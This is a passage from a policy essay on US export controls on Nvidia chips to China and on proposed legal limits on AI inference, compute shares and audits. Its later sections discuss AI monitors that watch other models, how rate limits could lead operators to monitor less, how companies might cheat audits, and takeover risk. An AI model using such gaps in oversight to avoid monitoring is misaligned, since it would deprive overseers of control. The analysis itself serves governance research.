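Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits that description closely. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. With an area under 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2. Nvidia in effect took a full-size chip and disabled most of its arithmetic. The H20's links ran at 900 gigabytes per second again, since the rule no longer limited them, and its memory was faster than the H100's. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*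 (2025) describes the H20 line as explicitly designed to comply with the earlier curbs.

The table compares the chips with the limits they faced. The H200's TPP and memory figures come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the others are widely published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Limits in force | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
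| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 2022: TPP 4,800 and links 600 | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Same | No licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.3 | Same | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.3 | Same | No licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 2023: TPP 2,400, or 1,600 with density 3.2 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | 2026: TPP 21,000 or memory 6.5 | Case-by-case review |

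### Why a chip with few FLOP/s can serve models well

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H800's FLOP/s but can generate text faster, because memory bandwidth usually limits decode more than arithmetic does.

Suppose four chips run Llama 3 70B for 32 sessions, each with 10,000 tokens of context. To generate one token for every session, the chips have to read about 245 gigabytes from memory. Four H20s need 15 milliseconds for the reading and 9 for the arithmetic. Four H800s need 19 milliseconds for the reading and little more than 1 for the arithmetic. If the reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly and communication takes no time, each session gets 65 tokens per second on the H20s and 54 on the H800s.

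The H800 is much faster at other work. With 300 sessions of 1,000 tokens each, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on the H20s, and a round takes 72 milliseconds, compared with 18 on the H800s. Arithmetic also limits prefill, so reading a 10,000-token input takes at least 2.6 seconds on four H20s and 0.4 on four H800s. An operator with both kinds of chip could use the H800s for prefill and the H20s for decode.

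According to Verdict (2025), the H20 doesn't match Nvidia's best chips in training but is suitable for inference. A company with enough H20s can also train models. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a policy group saying that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely broke a separate restriction on supercomputers.

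### Memory bandwidth as a legal limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restricted certain high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which came with such memory attached. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that, from April 9, 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 and any other chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The criteria did not include arithmetic performance, the basis of the 2023 rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

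Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended that month, about a tenth of its revenue. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

In July, the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all. Fortune (2025) describes this as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China the H200, which has faster memory than the H20 and almost seven times the TPP. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* attributes the approval of H200 sales to Nvidia's lobbying.

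Under the January rule, the bureau reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Otherwise, it refuses them by default. The bandwidth limit affects training as well as decode because, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains, faster memory helps developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. The limits fit chips that already existed. The rule names AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,800, as an example.

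The rule also makes redesign much harder than earlier rules did. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. The total TPP exported to China can't exceed half the total that American customers have received of the same product, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. Moving memory off the package wouldn't avoid the 6,500 bandwidth limit, because any memory bandwidth that a company doesn't report as part of the chip's links to other chips counts towards it. An independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment.

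In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. For these customers, the rule works much like a cap on FLOP/s measured by peak capacity. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

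But the threshold again leaves out memory bandwidth. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, so a data centre with H200s gets over 40 percent more memory bandwidth within the same allowance. A data centre full of H20s would seem to be exempt, since the rule covers chips in the 2023 categories and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below them.

### Reaching all thresholds or any one

The 2022 rule was easy to satisfy because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could stay below whichever was easier. If reaching either one had triggered the requirement, the H800 would still have needed a licence because of its TPP, despite its slower links.

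The bureau already used such an "any one" rule for a less restricted category of chips. Berkeley Lab lists the thresholds for that category as 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second of transfer. In the more restricted category, an "any one" rule would also have covered fast network switches, which move a lot of data but don't run AI models. The bureau kept such products out by requiring a product to meet both thresholds.

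The January 2026 rule applies the "any one" principle to the H200 and similar chips, which lose the case-by-case review if they exceed either limit. If the bureau had applied the same principle in 2023, by keeping a separate link-speed threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, the H20 would have needed a licence because its links run at 900. Nvidia could still have avoided that by slowing the links to 400 and keeping the fast memory, since no threshold yet applied to memory bandwidth.

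### How long the regulators took

About a month after the first rule, Nvidia announced a chip that complied with it. The bureau took about a year to publish the second rule, which took effect in November 2023. Reports of the H20 chip appeared that month, but the licence requirement for it came almost 17 months later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was slowest to respond to rented computing. Its October 2023 rule included a comment warning that Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting computers in other countries. The bureau replied that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. Its rule on the subject took effect in November 2026, about 37 months later.

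Some of the delays had causes other than slow drafting. The bureau had put its first rule into force without public comment, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment. The later changes to the H20's status probably depended at least as much on trade policy as on technical analysis. A regulator of tokens or sessions would face similar pressure from companies and other parts of government.

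Some buyers also ignored the rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is the power used by 1.5 million H100s at about a kilowatt each. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, though they acknowledge that the Chinese figure includes ordinary servers. If the estimate is roughly right, a tighter threshold may have encouraged smuggling as well as redesign.

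### Chips at sale and software in use

Export rules mostly apply when a company sells a chip. The chip's specifications are published and hard to change afterwards, so a laboratory can test a sample and learn something about the whole shipment. A test of running software goes out of date much sooner because an operator can switch models, alter the batch size or shorten the context between requests. To adapt to the chip rules, Nvidia had to develop a product and persuade customers to buy it, which also showed the regulator what had changed. An operator could adapt within minutes to a limit on sessions, without telling anyone.

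The comparison therefore probably understates how quickly operators would respond to limits on inference, and may also understate how quickly a regulator could tighten them. The H20s already in China kept working after the licence requirement, whereas a provider could apply a lower rate limit to all its customers on the same day.

Hardware can change after a sale. Another comment in the 2023 rule called supercomputers a moving target, because a Chinese operator could buy a system below the legal threshold and quietly upgrade it with parts from elsewhere. The November 2026 rule addresses a similar problem by also covering data centres that start serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive. It adds up the computing that linked data centres provide to these customers, including sites that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether these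 count as linked, and to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

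## Do combined limits close the gaps?

Each version of the chip export rules left at least one important specification unrestricted, and Nvidia kept that specification high. A law on inference could limit several quantities at once. Suppose an operator may perform at most 10^18 FLOP/s in total, run at most 20,000 sessions at the same time and generate at most 50 tokens per second in each session. The first limit is roughly the combined peak speed of 1,000 H100s, or a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. The other two together allow 20,000 × 50 = 10^6 tokens per second.

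### Compute, sessions and speed together

If we ignore attention and the reading of input, each token takes 2N FLOP. The operator uses up both totals at once when 2N × 10^6 = 10^18, so N = 5 × 10^11. With a model of any other size, one total runs out first:

| Active parameters | Tokens per second under the FLOP/s cap alone | FLOP/s under the session and speed limits alone | What all three limits allow |
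|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^17 | 10^6 tokens per second, at 10% of the FLOP/s cap |
| 5 × 10^11 | 10^6 | 10^18 | 10^6 tokens per second, at the full FLOP/s cap |
| 5 × 10^12 | 10^5 | 10^19 | 10^5 tokens per second, or 2,000 full-speed sessions |

Under the FLOP/s cap alone, an operator could switch to the smallest of these models and run 200,000 sessions at 50 tokens per second, or 13,000 at 750. Under the session and speed limits alone, it could switch to the largest and run at ten times the FLOP/s cap. Combining the limits prevents both. It also gives developers a size to aim for, because a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters can use both allowances in full.

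Operators can get around part of this by mixing model sizes. An operator that gives 1,818 sessions to the largest model and 18,182 to the smallest uses up both totals almost exactly. Each model then produces 91 percent of what it could with the whole allowance to itself. This mix would suit a team in which a large model plans and small ones carry out the plans.

If agents read nine new tokens for every token they write, each output token takes about ten times as much computation, and the size at which both totals run out falls to 5 × 10^10.

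These limits would still be loose for a single project. An operator that put its whole allowance into one team of agents could generate the two billion output tokens of the second Fermat proof in 33 minutes, not counting the time agents wait for each other and for the proof checker. Restraining one team would require a much lower limit for each project.

### Adding context limits and task budgets

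A context limit does more with a FLOP/s cap than alone. In the earlier example of comparing every pair of passages, cutting the context from a million tokens to 100,000 raised the amount of reading from 190 million tokens to two billion. If only the context limit applied, the operator could rent more chips and finish just as fast. Under a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters reads a million tokens per second, so the shorter context lengthens the job from about three minutes to 33 minutes. For groups of three passages, the time rises from a little over an hour to five days. Attention takes more computation in a long context, which would somewhat narrow the difference between the long and short contexts. A model a tenth the size would cut the five days to half a day, if it could do the work.

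If the FLOP/s cap counts peak capacity, it may restrict context by itself. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory. If 20,000 sessions of Llama 3 70B share that memory, each has room for about 12,000 tokens of context, so a legal limit of 200,000 would hardly matter. A model with a compressed cache would need far less memory, so the legal limit could matter again.

Task budgets add stopping points, which the other limits lack. Under the other limits alone, the operator could generate 3 × 10^13 tokens in a year, more than 5,000 times the output of the first Fermat run. A budget of ten million tokens would force a team to stop and ask for more. A team generating tokens at the full permitted rate would have to ask every ten seconds. The rate limits, however, do little to prevent repeated attempts. The operator could run the 90 attempts from the earlier example side by side in 2.3 days,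 using less than 0.5% of its sessions.

The combinations people have actually proposed are simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four of the eight give numbers, and two of those, Aguirre's and Miotti's, cap both total FLOP (at 10^27) and FLOP/s. A system running at Aguirre's rate cap would reach the total in 116 days if all its work counted towards one output. Miotti's rate cap is lower, at 10^19 FLOP/s, so reaching the total would take a little over three years.

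### Exceeding any limit or all of them

A law with several limits, like the chip rules, has to specify whether an operator breaches it by exceeding any one limit or only by exceeding all of them. Adding another limit makes the first kind of law stricter but the second kind looser, because under the second kind an operator can comply by staying within any one limit.

Under an "all" rule, the operator in the example could keep to 20,000 sessions and ignore the other limits. If the hardware could run the largest model at 750 tokens per second in each session, the operator would perform 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, 150 times the cap. The 2022 export rule had this form, which allowed Nvidia to sell the H800.

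An "all" rule makes sense when the danger comes from the combination. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes strict liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability, for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A system that lacks one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability. His two compute caps follow the "any" form, since each is a hard limit regardless of the other.

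The EU AI Act also has alternative triggers. According to Caputo, a model below the training FLOP threshold can still fall into the systemic-risk category if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has them. Caputo expects the FLOP threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only trigger with a definite cutoff. Under a law on inference, regulators might likewise enforce the limit that is easiest to check and neglect the others.

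A regulator could also use both forms at different levels, so that exceeding any limit requires a report or a licence, and exceeding all of them is illegal. An operator could still avoid the ban by staying within one limit, but the regulator would know about it.

### Harmless uses that need speed or scale

The strict form would restrict some services that hardly anyone worries about, such as live translation. A speaker produces about four tokens per second, so 100,000 simultaneous calls need 400,000 tokens per second. With a model of 5 × 10^9 active parameters, the service would use less than one percent of the FLOP/s cap, even counting the input, but it would exceed the session limit fivefold.

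Speech is also sensitive to delay. If a translation model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each sentence, the listener waits two seconds at 50 tokens per second and about an eighth of a second at 750. Some speech models generate sound directly as audio tokens. A model that needs 100 audio tokens for each second of speech couldn't keep up with a conversation under a limit of 50 tokens per second. A legislator could exempt audio tokens or set a separate limit for them, but either would require another definition in the law.

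The most awkward case is AI that monitors other AI. Suppose each working session has its own monitor that reads everything it writes. If the monitor is a tenth the size of the model it watches, it adds only about a tenth to the computation. But each monitor also takes up a session, so only 10,000 of the 20,000 sessions could do other work. An operator could have each monitor check several sessions in turn, but warnings would then come later. The easiest response would be to monitor less, but that is also the worst option.

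Exempting monitors would remove that incentive, but the regulator would then have to verify that exempt sessions really were monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep logs linking every monitoring job to the work it monitors. An auditor could use such a log to find a supposed monitor that wasn't monitoring anything.

### What stays open

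Better algorithms weaken every limit, since a better model gets more out of each operation, token and session. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. In the same research, the transformer design alone accounts for a 7.2-fold saving, about two years' worth at once. Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting only computation or only algorithms lets capabilities grow through the other, so their draft treaty also bans some AI research, which no combination of inference limits does.

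An operator can also get around the limits by running for longer, unless a task budget applies and the regulator can tell which tasks belong together. At 10^18 FLOP/s, an operator performs 10^25 operations in 116 days, which equals the EU's compute threshold for training a model.

The limits also don't cover ordinary software that a model writes or calls. Most such software works with whole numbers and text, so a limit on floating-point operations wouldn't cover it either. A regulator could count all computing, but then an AI law would also apply to payroll systems and web servers.

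Splitting the work among operators defeats any limit that applies to each operator separately. A hundred companies that each stay within the example's limits could together generate 10^8 tokens per second. They might be honest competitors, or one project using a hundred company names. On a smaller scale, Ansari lists users who spread their queries over many accounts as a distinct kind of adversary. Caputo expects many small developers to be harder to oversee than a few large ones, and suggests that regulators who can't watch every company watch the main techniques instead. That could work for training methods. It's less clear what regulators would watch if a hundred companies ran the same published model.

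Finally, the meter misses computation when the model reasons without outputting tokens or when the chips are hidden. Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, a much lower threshold than most proposals use. Yet an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s at peak speed could generate about 16,000 tokens per second with a model of 5 × 10^11 active parameters, ignoring the computation needed to process input. That is more than twice the average output of the first Fermat run.

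Adding limits helps against cheating only if the regulator has independent evidence for each one. If the regulator calculates the token rate, number of sessions and context length from the same usage log, an operator who falsifies the log can break all three limits unnoticed. Chip counts or power readings can contradict the log, but they measure computing capacity, which the simplest compute cap already limits.

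### One cap or several

The case for a single compute cap is mostly about enforcement. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a global limit must be hard and as unambiguous as possible, and that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate for it to be checked. Overseers could rely on readings from the chips, without access to models or data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also favours compute as the main trigger because it is objective, already appears in legislation and allows regulators to intervene early. A session limit loses much of that simplicity once someone has to decide which sessions belong together.

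Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and that regulators might eventually need rules based on capability or risk instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises a similar objection to thresholds in general, that they focus attention on what can be measured even when that doesn't fully capture the risk. The objection also applies to limits on tokens and sessions. For example, a token limit counts a million tokens of translation the same as a million tokens of malware.

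A law with several limits can also become outdated in more ways than a law with one. Caputo warns against laws that are too specific, citing the EU AI Act's use of the word "model". The word seemed reasonable when legislators wrote it, but systems and agents have since become significant sources of risk. "Session" could become outdated in the same way. The limits also depend on each other. If the regulator lowered the FLOP/s cap in the example tenfold and left the token limits unchanged, the favoured model size would also fall tenfold, whether or not anyone wanted that. The EU lets the Commission update its FLOP thresholds without a full vote of Parliament, and a law with several limits would need a similar power covering all of them.

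The value of a second limit depends on what the first one leaves uncovered. A compute cap doesn't limit the speed of a single session, so a per-session speed limit adds something. But the cap already restricts the total amount of AI work, so a limit on the number of sessions mainly stops operators from running small models in huge numbers. That matters only if small models can do the dangerous work, which seems a weak reason for a rule that would also shut down a translation service.

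Scher and colleagues would rather halt training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run than limit inference, because controls on inference would be more invasive. If such a model already exists, they say, governments need to control both training and inference.

### Limits on what the compute is for

An operator can also respond to any limit on inference by using the spare chips for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. If a law restricts how much the company may serve to customers, the company can use the spare chips to train models. The limits would still cover research agents, which also run in sessions, but not training runs or many experiments. The law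 could therefore speed up the development of the next model, even if it was meant to slow AI down.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would regulate how companies divide their compute. Its proposal for American companies, *How to pace the US frontier*, sets minimum shares for two uses, for example 70 percent for external customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. A 100 percent minimum for customers would amount to a pause. The rule doesn't limit speed, sessions or context. It is aimed at AI research, where a limit per project would also matter most, but unlike that limit, it doesn't require anyone to decide which agents form a team.

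Auditors would have to determine what each computation was for. The AI Futures Project wants them to have about as much access as privileged employees have, backed by harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could serve a cooperating customer that generated training data and sold it back.

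Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, and much research is both. The proposal avoids having to separate them by requiring companies to publish the research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the computation and share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this could make the safety research less useful, since companies might keep their best code and methods out of it. It suggests starting with a 5 percent share, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

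It concedes other objections too. A constant share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and the models could help with safety research. Legitimate safety work can make models more capable. During a pause, companies could still make inference more efficient and might have stockpiled training data in advance. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on assessed risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, would be better if done well. But it would depend on assessors' judgement, which companies could pressure and a hostile government could abuse. Compute shares are cruder but leave less room for judgement.

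A cap set as a share of compute also allows more compute as the company grows. Five percent of a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s is 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a model with 10^11 active parameters to generate 25 million tokens per second, or about 4,000 times the average output of the first Fermat run. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so the same share is four times as large a year later. An absolute cap stays fixed, which is a reason to consider using both.

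Dean and Larsen developed the idea further in November 2026. Their plan begins with regular public reports on how each company uses its compute, checked by independent auditors, and then moves compute away from capabilities research. Their example, in percent of a company's compute:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used for training | 66 | 20 |
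| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

How much such a shift would slow progress depends on how well researchers can manage without chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents. In this model, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 percent would slow progress by about 42 percent if labour stayed the same, and by 70 percent if labour fell in proportion. A token limit that halved labour but didn't reduce the compute for experiments would slow it by 32 percent. The exponents are rough, but they illustrate why Tadepalli prefers rules that restrict research compute.

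Customers would have more computing power but wait longer for better models. Gan uses a model to weigh these effects and finds that taking safety compute from capabilities research hurts customers less if research already has a large enough share, about 64 percent in the baseline. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan says the results depend on assumed risks, and they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

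In the blog version of their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) don't claim that it would be enough. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, which is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They also expect their basic auditing method to fail if companies have strong reasons to cheat, and think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent.

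Companies could also game the definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI.

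A different rule would let companies use only older models for AI research, for example ones they finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project expects this to slow progress less at first and more later, the reverse of what it expects from a fixed share. Elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the two about equally and would ideally combine them. The commentator Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody yet knows how to put pacing into operation and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed.

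Rules on what compute may be used for would need much of the same record-keeping as limits on tokens or sessions. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can escape almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors, so regulators need a full account of the compute in any case. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record the model, tokens, time window and GPU-hours of each inference job. It would also record which agent started which research job. A task budget needs that information, and today's billing records don't include it. The log would still not link two agents that cooperate only through a shared file.
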